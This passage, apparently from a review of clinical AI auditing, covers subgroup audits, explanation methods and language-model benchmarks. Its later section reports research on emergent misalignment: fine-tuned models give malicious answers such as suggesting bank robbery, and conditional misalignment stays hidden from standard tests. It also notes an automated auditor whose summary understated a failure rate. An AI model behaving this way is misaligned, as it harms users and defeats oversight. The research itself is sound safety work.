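Eleven years of records at the Royal Adelaide Hospital yielded only 50,363 usable hip images, and the developers had used most of them for training. An auditor can save work by searching radiology reports for the rare cases instead of waiting for them to turn up, and can use the risk ranking to decide which subgroups are worth the effort.

Small samples probably explain why the two studies of the hip-fracture detector differed on neck fractures. The 2019 study included 81 neck fractures and found significantly lower sensitivity for them than for fractures overall. The 2022 audit included 23 and found no substantial drop in AUROC. The studies used different measures, but an auditor with 23 cases could easily miss a difference of seven percentage points in sensitivity.

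Testing more subgroups raises the risk of false alarms. If a model has no weak subgroups and an auditor runs 20 independent tests at the usual 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

### Automating the stress tests

Audits take a lot of expert time. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) describes ModelAuditor, a program meant to automate part of the work for image models. It uses a language model to ask the developer where and how the clinic will use the system. Two copies of the language model then debate which performance measures to report and which of 22 image changes, such as blur, dimmer light or heavier compression, best match that setting. Ordinary software applies the changes to a sample of the developer's images and measures the effect, and the language model writes a report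 and suggests fixes. An audit takes five to ten minutes on a laptop and costs about 50 cents.

The researchers first tried the program on a prize-winning melanoma classifier, telling it that rural clinics would use the classifier with smartphone cameras. A modest change in brightness reduced the classifier's sensitivity from 0.59 to 0.47. The program also found that the classifier worked best on centred, slightly enlarged moles and that it was overconfident. On a separate collection of less tidy photographs, the classifier's AUROC did fall by more than 15%.

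The forecast was therefore right that performance would drop, but this doesn't show that it can predict by how much. The simulation measured sensitivity under one change at a time, while the result on real photographs was an AUROC, and those photographs differed in lighting, framing and background together. The program's plain-language summary also seriously understated the failure rate. It said the classifier would miss every third melanoma under typical clinic lighting, but a sensitivity of 0.47 means missing more than half.

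Kuhn and Buettner then tested the suggested fixes on three tasks: finding cancer in lymph-node slides from a new hospital, reading chest X-rays from a new source, and classifying skin lesions from an Australian clinic after training on images from Vienna. The fixes were augmentations, which alter training images at random so the model learns to tolerate such changes. The researchers compared them with no augmentation and with AutoAugment, a general-purpose set of augmentations. The table gives the balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) on the slides for four types of network.

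| Network | Standard test, no augmentation | New hospital, no augmentation | New hospital, AutoAugment | New hospital, ModelAuditor | Share of the drop recovered by ModelAuditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 98.9% | 87.1% | 91.8% | 95.3% | 70% |
| ResNet-152 | 99.0% | 88.5% | 93.5% | 94.9% | 61% |
| VGG-19 | 98.9% | 95.2% | 96.2% | 96.3% | 29% |
| ViT | 98.3% | 73.8% | 86.4% | 88.4% | 60% |

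The last column is calculated from the published results. Kuhn and Buettner report recovering 15–25% of lost performance, which doesn't match these figures. AutoAugment, which requires no audit, would also have produced much of the gain. On chest X-rays, ModelAuditor's fixes beat AutoAugment by only 0.1 to 0.7 AUROC points on a 100-point scale. They were more useful for skin lesions, where AutoAugment made three of the four networks worse and ModelAuditor's fixes improved all four, by 0.2 to 4.9 points.

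The researchers did not compare these fixes with ones a specialist had picked without an audit, so it isn't clear how much the simulated tests contributed. When a fresh copy of the program audited the retrained ViT network, it predicted consistent performance across equipment and preparation methods, but the network's balanced accuracy at the new hospital was still almost ten points below its score on the standard test. A cheap automated audit is a reasonable way to look for weaknesses early, but a developer should not use a clean report as evidence that a model is ready for another hospital.

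### Access, independence and untested failures

The failures an auditor can find depend on what the developer will share. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) reports that a company's own team can usually inspect everything, while outside researchers can often only submit inputs and observe outputs. Liu and colleagues argue that this limited access provides most of the benefit, as long as auditors can test their own cases. They consider the full training data a low priority because a network can make almost no errors on its training cases and still fail elsewhere.

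That is probably right for measuring failures, but explaining them can require more information. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace the racial gap in care-management software to its use of cost as the training label because they knew what the software had learned to predict. Someone with only the scores and patient records could have found the gap but would have had to guess the cause. An auditor without the training data should at least receive a detailed description of it, which Liu and colleagues say developers can provide without disclosing the data itself.

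The people with the most access to a system are also its least independent auditors. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) note in *Can AI be Auditable?* that internal audits can improve a product before release, but that companies rarely publish the results and outsiders don't see them as independent. External auditors are more credible, but if they start after release, harm may continue until someone fixes the problem. Some of the people who built the hip-fracture detector helped audit it and published its failures, which a company with a product to sell may be less willing to do.

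Even independent auditors can disagree if nobody has specified what the system must achieve. Vadlamani and colleagues cite COMPAS, software that American courts used to predict reoffending. Journalists at ProPublica found it unfair because its false positive rates differed by race, while its developer defended it by arguing that its scores were calibrated across groups. Vadlamani and colleagues propose that an audit should estimate the risk that a system breaks a measurable requirement, and state how uncertain that estimate is. For a clinical system, someone would first have to set the requirement, such as a maximum miss rate for each type of fracture, and the auditor would need reliable diagnoses to check the system against. *Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare*, a review of the field, found no agreed guidance on which roles an audit team needs and no formal rule on how often to audit.

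An audit can't show how a system handles a type of case that the audit doesn't include, however much access or independence the auditors have. The hip-fracture developers excluded 18,981 of 69,344 hip images because they showed metal implants, so the audit didn't test how the detector would handle a fracture beside an old implant. The system screens out such images automatically, and its safety for those patients depends on that filter working. An audit can also miss cases by chance. If one patient in 1,000 has an unusual bone disease that the model can't handle, a random audit sample of 400 patients will include nobody with the disease about two-thirds of the time.

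## Explaining what a model has learned

An audit covers only the cases that somebody thought to collect. A developer who knows what a model has learned can sometimes work out how it would treat other cases too. The pneumonia team did this when they saw from a readable rule about asthma that their models might wrongly send some patients home. People who want to predict a system's behaviour can judge an explanation by whether it helps them foresee what the model will do with a new case.

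*Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that people should be able to understand an explanation, check it with a controlled experiment and use it to change the model's behaviour precisely. Many published explanations only have to look sensible to a doctor, which is a much easier standard to meet.

### Models that people can read

The surest way to pass the test is to use a model simple enough to work through by hand. CURB-65, a scoring rule for pneumonia, gives one point each for confusion, high blood urea, fast breathing, low blood pressure and age 65 or over. A doctor can calculate the score for any patient, even one unlike anyone in the original data, and get the same answer as a computer.

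Additive models, such as the one Caruana and colleagues fitted to the pneumonia records in 2015, are more flexible but still sums, so a developer can calculate the effect of an edit in advance. If the asthma term lowers the log-odds of death by 0.4, setting it to zero multiplies the predicted odds by e^0.4, or about 1.5, for every patient with asthma. A predicted risk of 5% becomes 7.3% and one of 20% becomes 27%, while predictions for other patients barely change.

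Readable models may lose little accuracy when the inputs are facts that doctors already use. Caruana and colleagues compared their additive model with two methods that combine many decision trees. For pneumonia deaths, the additive model had an AUROC of 0.86 and the better tree method had 0.85. For readmission to hospital within 30 days, both had 0.78.

But the readmission model had nearly 4,000 features. A doctor could look up the reasons for one patient's score, but nobody could keep thousands of curves in mind and spot every suspicious one. Even a short, readable model shows only how it calculates a prediction. The asthma rule linked asthma to lower risk, but the doctors had to supply the reason.

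### Heat maps over images

An additive model of an X-ray would need a curve for each pixel, and no doctor could judge whether such a curve was right. Developers of image models usually offer heat maps instead, which are the saliency maps that helped to expose the COVID-19 shortcuts. The earliest gradient maps, according to *Consistent explainable image quality assessment for medical imaging*, calculate how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. Grad-CAM, a widely used method, works on a coarser grid. It takes the filters in one of the network's last layers and calculates

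weight of a filter = average effect on the output of a small increase in the filter's activity

heat at a location = sum over all filters of (weight × the filter's activity at that location)

and sets any negative total to zero.

*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) tested seven saliency methods on ten findings. Two radiologists outlined each finding on the test images, and three others did the same to provide a human standard for comparison. The researchers averaged the predictions of 30 networks and scored the methods' heat maps only on images where the networks had correctly detected the finding.

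Grad-CAM did best overall, but on average its highlighted areas overlapped with the reference outlines about 27% less than the areas marked by the second group of radiologists. Its hottest point fell inside the outline 29% less often than the point a radiologist chose. The results varied a lot by finding. On consolidation, where fluid or other material fills the air spaces of the lung, Grad-CAM overlapped with the reference better than the radiologists did. The networks detected tubes and other devices very well, with an AUROC of 0.969, but the hottest point landed on the device in only 36% of cases.

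When a map misses the device, the networks may have used something else in the image, in which case the map has revealed a shortcut, or they may have used the device, in which case the map is wrong. Saporta and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right. In their study, Grad-CAM also located findings better when the model was more confident, so a doctor would get the worst maps in the cases where the model was least confident.

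Even an accurate heat map shows where a network found evidence in an image without showing what it detected there. A chest tube lies in the same part of the chest as the collapsed lung it treats, so a heat map centred on that area is consistent with a network that detects collapsed lungs or one that detects tubes. The two networks would give very different results for a new patient who has a collapsed lung but no tube.

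Developers often check heat maps by asking clinicians how plausible the maps look. In the evaluation of *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray classifier, clinicians reviewed 100 maps and gave them an average plausibility score of 4.39 out of 5. All 100 maps came from images that the model had classified correctly, and the clinicians did not have to predict the model's output. They still found that 9% of the maps highlighted artefacts.

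### Dividing a prediction among its inputs

Feature attributions give each input a share of the credit for one prediction. SHAP, one of the best-known methods, adds the inputs one at a time, records how much each changes the prediction, and averages these changes over the possible orders. The table shows the risk that an invented model with two inputs returns when each input has either a typical value or a particular patient's value.

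| | Typical age | Patient's age |
|---|---|---|
| Typical blood pressure | 10% | 14% |
| Patient's blood pressure | 16% | 30% |

Blood pressure adds 6 points to the risk if it comes first and 16 if it comes after age, so its share is the average, 11 points. Age adds 4 points if it comes first and 14 if it comes after blood pressure, so its share is 9. The two shares add up to the 20-point difference between the typical patient's risk and this patient's.

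Suppose the next patient has the same blood pressure but a typical age. Someone using the first patient's explanation would subtract age's 9 points from 30% and expect a risk of 21%, but the model returns 16%. The attributions were correct for the first patient, but the effect of each input depends on the other, and two separate attributions can't show that. A full SHAP analysis of many patients can reveal some of these interactions, but it takes much longer to read.

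Attributions also change when a developer retrains the model. Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, in *Agree to Disagree*, repeatedly trained one type of network to detect fluid in the lungs on 77,483 chest X-rays, of which 47% showed the condition. They changed only details such as the random seed, and the networks' accuracy stayed close to 76%. The researchers then trained a simple classifier to tell, from an explanation alone, which of two networks had produced it. They defined

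consistency = 1 − average of 2 × |classifier's accuracy − 0.5|

The consistency is 1 if the classifier can only guess, with an accuracy of 0.5, and 0 if it is always right. SHAP explanations scored 0.33, which means the classifier told the two networks apart about 83% of the time. Integrated gradients, a method that adds up pixel effects along a path from a blank image to the real one, scored 0.17. Combining three networks raised the SHAP score only to 0.34.

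This measure is strict because a classifier can learn to recognise a small but regular difference that a doctor would never notice. A score of 0.33 therefore doesn't mean that two-thirds of each explanation changed. But Watson and colleagues also found visible differences over the heart and lungs and in the background of the images. Standard checks of explanation quality did not detect the inconsistency, and they concluded that the networks themselves had learned different things. If so, an explanation can be faithful to one trained network but be a poor guide to the next version, and a developer has to repeat the analysis after every retraining.

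The support vector machine, a much older type of model, scored 0.94 on the same measure. That result comes from images of handwritten digits, so it doesn't show that such a model would give stable explanations of X-rays.

### Redrawing the image

*Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* describes a counterfactual explanation as the smallest clinically plausible change to a patient's features that would alter the model's output. For images, a second network has to generate the change. The altered image can reveal properties such as colour or texture, which a heat map can't isolate because they are spread across the image.

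*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* is the most thorough medical example. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, a team that included all three researchers behind the COVID-19 shortcut study, examined five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless lookalikes. Two came from smartphone apps, two from academic research, and one was a smaller copy of a competition winner.

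For each classifier, the team trained a generator to redraw skin images. Each redrawn image had to look real, keep enough of the original to reconstruct it, and receive a chosen score from the classifier. The generator produced a "benign" and a "malignant" version of each image. Two dermatologists then compared the pairs, without knowing which version was which, and wrote down every difference they saw.

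All five classifiers responded to how dark the lesion was, as dermatologists do. Most also responded to the surrounding skin, including its hair, brown spots and tint, but these features did not affect their scores in the same way. Making an image pinker led to a more benign score from DeepDerm, an academic model, and a more malignant score from Scanoma, an app.

The team then tested whether the finding about tint could predict how the classifiers behave. They digitally shifted the colour of 20,260 images and scored them again with each classifier. The scores moved in the directions expected from the dermatologists' notes, and the largest change was a fall of 0.17 in DeepDerm's score, on a 0-to-1 scale. A developer who had read the audit could therefore have foreseen that a clinic with different lighting would get different results, and in which direction each classifier would err.

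The developer could not have foreseen the size of the effect. The dermatologists' notes record how often an attribute differed between the two versions, which depends partly on how easy the difference is to see. Colour was the only attribute the team tested in this way, because existing software could not reliably alter most of the others, such as the pattern of pigment, without changing something else. When a redrawn image had darker skin around the lesion, the team could not tell whether the classifier was responding to skin tone or to dim lighting.

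DeGrave and colleagues also found that a classifier's agreement with dermatologists is a poor sign of its accuracy. The classifier Scanoma agreed best with the two dermatologists about which version of an image looked more malignant, but other classifiers were better at recognising melanoma. In *Development and validation of an AI algorithm*, a study of retinal scans, eye specialists could hardly distinguish generated counterfactuals from real images, but even realistic counterfactuals can misrepresent what the classifier uses.

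The computing and expert time required limit who can do this. Each generator took between a week and a month to train on one graphics card, and the team needed ten generators, one for each classifier on each of two image collections. At the reported pace of 20 pairs in half an hour, each dermatologist would have needed about 24 hours to compare 192 pairs per classifier.

People can also report only the differences they can see and name. DREAM, a later audit method listed in Stanford University's *All Publications*, looks for the signals that let networks infer demographic attributes from medical images and measures how much of the networks' performance those signals explain. The signals it found explained about 42% of the performance in dermatology and only about 15% in radiology.

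### Features inside the network

A newer approach examines the numbers that a network computes on the way to its output. One of these numbers often takes part in representing many different things, so reading them singly tells a person little. A sparse autoencoder is a small extra network that translates them into a longer list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *SCALE* (2026) gives the usual form. For a list of internal numbers x,

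features: z = max(0, Ax + a)

reconstruction: x̂ = Bz + b

loss = average of (squared difference between x and x̂) + λ × (sum of the features)

Training adjusts A, a, B and b. The first part of the loss keeps the translation accurate, and the second pushes most features to zero. The developer sets the strength of the second part with λ. *SCALE*, which analyses cancer tissue, turns 1,536 internal numbers into 12,288 features. Developers hope that each feature will correspond to something a pathologist would recognise.

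A few features can keep much of the useful information in a medical image model. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning*, Wesp, Holland and colleagues (2026) used only ten features to recover up to 87.8% of such a model's performance on later tasks. This figure does not show whether people can understand the features.

In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) tested descriptions of features in MAIRA-2, a model that drafts chest X-ray reports. A general language model read 50 examples and described what activated a feature, such as the placement or removal of a chest tube. It then used the description to predict whether the feature would be active in up to 200 new examples, which is close to the test of foresight.

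Of the 16,384 features, 288 (1.8%) had descriptions that predicted well, scoring above 0.75 on a scale where guessing gives about 0.5. For 7,500 features (46%), the descriptions did worse than guessing. The language model was given only text, so some of those features may have a clear meaning in the images that the descriptions missed. Even so, a developer who relied on these descriptions would understand only a small part of what MAIRA-2 computes.

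The researchers also tried to steer the reports by strengthening or weakening a feature. If this worked reliably, a developer could stop the model from mentioning a finding that it often gets wrong. They describe the success as mixed. Some reports changed as intended, some also changed in unrelated ways, and others did not change at all.

In *Transferable Named Sparse Features for Morphology-based Gleason Grading*, Zafeiriou, Kallipolitis and Maglogiannis (2026) had more control because they built their system around the features. The system grades prostate cancer by assigning tissue to Gleason patterns 3, 4 and 5, from least to most abnormal. The team further trained a sparse autoencoder to match pathologists' drawings of six tissue structures. This gave names to 69 of the autoencoder's 2,048 features, and a grading network used all 2,048. To test how much the grades depended on the named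 features, the team set them to zero and counted how often the system still assigned each pattern. The table compares the results on 100 test slides with those from removing equally large and active sets of unnamed features.

| Pattern | Named features removed | Change in how often the system assigned the pattern | Change after removing unnamed features (20 random sets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 16 | −97.8% | −9.5% to +11.1% |
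| 4 | 34 | −54.4% | −8.3% to +11.9% |
| 5 | 20 | −88.0% | −14.9% to +31.1% |

This is much stronger evidence than a plausible heat map, because the experiment changes what the network receives and measures the result. The explanation is incomplete, however, because on the full set of 506 slides the network still made about half of its pattern 4 assignments without any of the named features for that pattern. It must also have relied on features that nobody had named.

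Deleting features would be an unreliable way to control the system. Deleting the features for well-formed glands, which indicate pattern 3, increased how often the system assigned pattern 4 by 52% and pattern 5 by 19%. A developer who deleted them to reduce false alarms would have made many grades more severe.

Sparse autoencoders also have the seed problem, since two trained on the same data can learn different features. Zafeiriou and colleagues repeated the naming process seven times, including three times with newly trained autoencoders. The maps' accuracy hardly changed for five of the six structures. For the sixth, areas of dead tissue inside glands, the AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.86. Training on the pathologists' drawings probably contributed to this stability, and a developer who analyses an existing product can't count on it.

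### Do explanations help clinicians notice a faulty model?

A hospital may hope that explanations will help its doctors catch model errors that testing missed. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested this in a randomised study of 457 American hospital clinicians. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. They judged some cases without AI help, some with predictions from a standard model, and some with predictions from a deliberately biased model. One biased model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half of the clinicians also saw heat maps as explanations, which for the biased models highlighted irrelevant parts of the X-ray.

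Without any AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. The table shows how far this changed, in percentage points.

| | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The biased predictions hurt far more than the standard ones helped, and the heat maps did not solve the problem. The difference of about two points between the groups who saw biased predictions could easily be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The clinicians answered written cases online, and they might be more careful with real patients or have less time to study a heat map.

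*Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports a more favourable result. Three radiologists read 912 CT images, and with heat maps their accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% and their reading time fell by about a quarter. But every radiologist read the images first without the maps and then again with them, so some of the gain may come from seeing each image twice. The model also usually highlighted the right place, so the study can't show whether radiologists would notice if a model was wrong.

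### The dispute over whether models must be explainable

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin (2019) argues in *Stop explaining black box machine learning models for high stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead* that people should not have to rely on explanations of opaque models. She points out that an explanation that always matched a model would be the model itself, so any simpler explanation must be wrong in some cases. She also argues that accurate models don't have to be opaque, particularly when the data are tables of meaningful facts. She would not allow an opaque model to make high-stakes decisions where a readable one is equally accurate.

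The pneumonia and readmission results support Rudin's argument for interpretable models when the data are hospital records. The usual objection is that images are different because individual pixels mean nothing to a reader. For images, Rudin favours networks that justify a classification by comparing parts of the image with training examples. However, the measure of similarity is still learned, and a doctor may not agree with it.

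In the prostate system, a network using the sparse features outlined tissue patterns on familiar slides slightly less accurately (overlap score 0.728) than one using the original internal numbers (0.742). On slides from an outside hospital, the sparse-feature network did better on patterns 4 and 5. The more readable features may therefore help on unfamiliar slides, but the network that turns them into a grade is still opaque.

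Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, agree with Rudin that existing explanations of opaque models are unreliable. They argue that these explanations can't reassure a doctor about a single decision, because the doctor has to guess why the highlighted area mattered to the model and will tend to assume that it used what a doctor would have used. Unlike Rudin, they would rather rely on thorough validation, and they see explanations mainly as a way for developers and auditors to study a model as a whole.

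The study of biased models, published two years later, is consistent with their warning about explaining single decisions. The objection to relying on validation instead is that it can share the flaws of the data. Held-out tests did not expose the asthma problem, and a skin classifier that is sensitive to colour could pass if it were tested only under one clinic's lights. Roxana Daneshjou, a dermatologist who worked on the skin audit, told Stanford HAI that medical classifiers need vetting that examines how they reach their answers. Her position is closer to Ghassemi's than it sounds, because the audit drew its conclusions from many images and did not require doctors to trust the explanation of a single image.

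Alex London (2019), a philosopher, questions the demand for explanation in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium without fully understanding how it works. London argues that medicine often knows that a treatment works long before it knows why, and that a persuasive theory can be mistaken. Requiring explanations at the expense of accuracy could therefore harm patients. He wants evidence that a system is accurate and reliable, and he wants its use limited to the tasks it has been tested on.

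Two differences weaken the comparison with drugs. A drug trial measures what happens to patients who take the drug, whereas most model validations only compare predictions with records. A model's behaviour can also change with a new scanner or another training run, while aspirin has the same chemistry in every hospital. London's argument is strongest for a locked model that has been through a prospective trial, but few clinical models have been tested this way.

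His limit on use would have ruled out the pneumonia plan even without an explanation, because the records covered only patients in hospital care. The team had already written down the assumption behind the plan, but only the readable rule about asthma revealed a group of patients for whom it was false.

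## Language models and open-ended behaviour

London's advice to limit a system to the tasks it has been tested on is hard to follow with a language model, because people can ask it almost anything. The pneumonia network took 46 facts about a patient and returned one number, whereas a language model in a symptom checker or a hospital's drafting tool takes whatever a person types and returns text. Two patients with the same illness will rarely describe it in the same words, so even a large test covers very few of the inputs the model will receive.

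The output can also vary when the input doesn't. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. For a token with score z,

probability = e^(z/T) ÷ (sum of e^(z/T) over all tokens)

T is the temperature, a setting the developer can often choose. Suppose a reply to a patient begins "See a doctor", and at T = 1 the next word has a 90% probability of being "today" and a 10% probability of being "soon". Halving T squares the odds in favour of "today", from 9:1 to 81:1, so the probability of "soon" falls to 1.2%. As T approaches 0, the probability of "today" approaches 100%. Each chosen word becomes part of the input for the next step, so one unlikely word can change the rest of the reply. In a long conversation,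 every earlier reply is also part of the input, so a mistake can carry over into later answers.

The developer of such a product also knows much less about the training data. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace a racial gap to one label, and Zech and colleagues could trace a shortcut to two departments' scanners. A company that hasn't seen its foundation model's training text can't do the same, and can only test the finished model and train it further.

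### Bad advice on one subject, bad answers on others

Developers often adapt a foundation model by fine-tuning it on a few thousand examples, which can also change its behaviour on subjects those examples don't cover. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o to write insecure code and found that it then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. They named this effect emergent misalignment.

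*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) extended the experiment to advice. The team had GPT-4o write 6,000 user questions in each of eight subjects, including health, and give each question a correct, an obviously wrong and a subtly wrong answer. They fine-tuned copies of GPT-4o on each set of answers, then tested the copies on 44 other questions, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world. They counted an answer as misaligned if it showed an intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

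Models fine-tuned on any of the sets of wrong advice gave misaligned answers, but models fine-tuned on correct advice did not. For example, after fine-tuning on bad car-maintenance advice, GPT-4o suggested robbing a bank to someone who needed money quickly. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. This should worry clinical developers because reviewers are more likely to miss subtle errors. When the team mixed correct and subtly wrong health answers, 25% wrong answers were enough to cause misalignment. However, ten of the 44 test questions were about health, so part of the health models' score reflects bad medical advice rather than misalignment spreading to other subjects.

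Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model organisms for emergent misalignment*, produced emergent misalignment with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. They needed to train only a very small add-on to one layer of the model. According to Wang and colleagues, a model with 14 billion parameters in that study gave misaligned answers 40% of the time, while 99% of its answers were coherent. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026), a model fine-tuned on medical advice was asked questions on other subjects, and 360 of its 1,344 answers (26.8%) were misaligned. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026) lists relationships, gender roles and politics among the subjects that bad medical advice can affect.

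These experiments used thousands of deliberately bad answers, which differ from the mistakes in a hospital's own records. With ordinary human-written data, Wang and colleagues saw broad misalignment only when the fine-tuned model had become slightly incoherent or the original model was already slightly misaligned. The results still show that a developer can't use the subject of the examples to predict how widely fine-tuning will change a model's behaviour.

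Wang and colleagues looked for the cause by using a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's internal features before and after fine-tuning. One feature, which they called the "toxic persona", is normally most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and weakening it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned copies. They suggest that a foundation model learns to imitate many kinds of speaker from its original training text, and that fine-tuning on bad medical advice strengthens its imitation of a malicious speaker because doing so lowers the loss. The model would then also show more of that speaker's other habits.

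This feature might also give an early warning. It was already more active with only 5% wrong health answers in the mixture, when the model's misalignment score was still zero. But the team already knew which behaviour to look for, and a developer checking a new product might not. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that the competing explanations rest on different models, data and training methods, and considers the cause still unknown.

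### Repairing the damage

Wang and colleagues reversed the effect by taking the GPT-4o copy trained on insecure code and fine-tuning it on only 120 examples of secure code, which cut its misalignment score to 0.1%. The same number of examples of correct health advice cut it to 0.5%.

In *Correct, Don't Delete*, Epifano (2026) tested two ways to repair training data containing bad medical advice. He fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on 6,849 of Turner's bad medical answers mixed with an equal number of ordinary conversations. He then repeated the training after either deleting some of the bad answers or replacing them with correct ones. The table shows what share of the model's coherent answers to 56 general questions were misaligned, averaged over three training runs.

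| Share of bad answers changed | Deleted | Replaced with correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28.5% | 28.5% |
| 10% | 28.4% | 24.8% |
| 25% | 26.8% | 19.5% |
| 50% | 26.3% | 14.1% |

Deleting half of the bad advice barely helped, so the usual practice of removing errors from a training set would have left most of the problem in place. Replacing the same answers with correct ones cut the rate by half. Rewording bad answers without changing their content showed no clear benefit, which suggests that the correct content made the difference.

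Epifano also tried to repair the damaged model. A short round of further training on 1,712 corrected medical answers lowered the misalignment rate from 28.5% to 2.4%, while training on the same number of ordinary conversations lowered it only to 14.9%. Correct answers to different medical questions worked as well as corrections of the original bad answers, so a developer may not need to find every bad example. But the repaired models' medical answers still scored 10 to 13 points below the original model's 85.5 out of 100.

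Testing the models with a medical exam would have revealed almost none of this. Epifano gave 17 of the fine-tuned models MedQA, a widely used set of multiple-choice medical exam questions, and all scored within 0.31 percentage points of the original model. Yet when another language model graded written answers to medical questions, the original scored 93 and the models trained on the unaltered mixture scored between 36 and 40. In 2025, Alber and colleagues similarly found that a tiny share of false medical text in the training data can make a model harmful without lowering its benchmark scores.

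Some of the repairs may be weaker than they look. Epifano cites Rao and colleagues (2026), who found that rapid recovery largely disappears when researchers compare answers of the same length. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that a model can pass the standard questions and still misbehave on questions that resemble its bad training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to a question about being bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the question mentioned a fishing trip.

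Further training on harmless data didn't fully remove the misalignment. After training on 10,000 harmless conversations, a GPT-4o copy previously trained on insecure code gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. When the prompt also asked for the answer as computer code, the rate was about 0.4%, which is low but about ten times as high. A developer who finds wrong dosing advice in a training set should therefore test the repaired model with dosing questions in the same format as the training data.

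Epifano's study used small models, three runs per condition and other language models as judges, so the exact rates may not apply to a commercial product. However, the finding that replacing bad answers works better than deleting them also held for a second model, Gemma 4 12B, and for financial advice.

### Repeating and rewording a question

Even without further training, the same model can give different advice on the same medical problem. Gourabathina and colleagues found in 2025 that clinically meaningless changes to a patient's message can alter the treatment a language model recommends. A developer who writes every test question in tidy prose may therefore learn little about how the model responds to patients who write less tidily.

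In *AusClinBench*, Epstein (2026), an Australian general practitioner, tested ten models in July 2026. When he reworded 15 questions about Australian medical rules, the models' answers stayed consistent 67% to 93% of the time. When he challenged correct answers with a single line, most models kept their answers, but one changed 20% of them. The experiments were small, and other researchers can't reproduce them with the benchmark's software.

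He also ran one model twice on identical questions with the temperature set to zero, which in principle should always give the same answer. The two runs agreed on 276 of 284 results. An assessor therefore can't assume that a language model will always produce the same output from the same input, as they could with a locked image classifier.

Average scores conceal this kind of variation. HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, scores replies in medical conversations against checklists written by doctors. Besides the average, it reports the worst of several replies to the same conversation. Suppose a model gives a dangerous reply to a certain question 2% of the time. Its average looks good, but if 16 patients ask the question, the chance that at least one of them receives a dangerous reply is

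1 − 0.98¹⁶ ≈ 28%

A developer who tests each question once will usually see a safe answer. To estimate how often a model fails, the developer has to ask the same question many times. Even 300 safe replies can't rule out a failure rate of about 1%.

### What a benchmark score predicts

Benchmarks for medical language models have mostly used exam questions, which have one correct answer and supply all the facts needed to find it. AusClinBench is closer to daily practice. It tests whether a model gives the current Australian rules on subsidised medicines, billing, vaccination, professional duties and urgent referral. Between July and October 2026, Epstein put 142 questions to 28 models. He scored the answers by exact match and did not use a language model as a judge. The table shows seven of the models.

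| Model | Month tested (2026) | Correct | Wrong without declining | Declined to answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra Pro | September | 92.7% | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | 86.1% | 12.4% | 1.5% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | September | 79.6% | 18.2% | 2.2% |
| Kimi K2.6 | July | 61.8% | 23.5% | 14.7% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | October | 54.7% | 24.8% | 20.4% |
| Mistral Small | September | 53.3% | 46.7% | 0.0% |
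| Llama 4 Maverick | July | 51.5% | 47.8% | 0.7% |

Claude Haiku 5.5 and Mistral Small were about equally accurate, but Mistral Small gave nearly twice as many wrong answers, because Haiku often declined to answer. That difference matters in a clinic where a person takes over when the model declines. Epstein ran the October models through a different service with fewer controls, so their results are less comparable with the rest. The five best models from the July and September tests scored between 82.2% and 92.7%, but he asked too few questions to reliably tell any two of them apart.

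Epstein asked every question twice, once alone and once with the text of the relevant rule. After excluding a few questions that didn't suit the comparison, he counted 791 cases in which a model answered wrongly at least once. In 684 of them (86%), the model was wrong without the rule and right with it. One question concerned a clinic that wanted to publish genuine patient reviews on its website. Without the text, 12 of the 28 models gave the correct rule and penalty. With it, all 28 did.

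AusClinBench doesn't predict how a finished product will perform unless the product answers from the model alone. The models' unaided scores ranged from 51.5% to 92.7%, but when given the rule, every model answered at least 90% of the questions in the comparison correctly. A hospital choosing between two products by their models' unaided scores could pick the worse one if the other product supplied the right documents. Epstein proposes a minimum score for any model inside a clinical product, alongside tests of the product itself. He wrote all the answer keys alone, no independent clinician has reviewed them, and he has no doctors' scores to compare with the models'.

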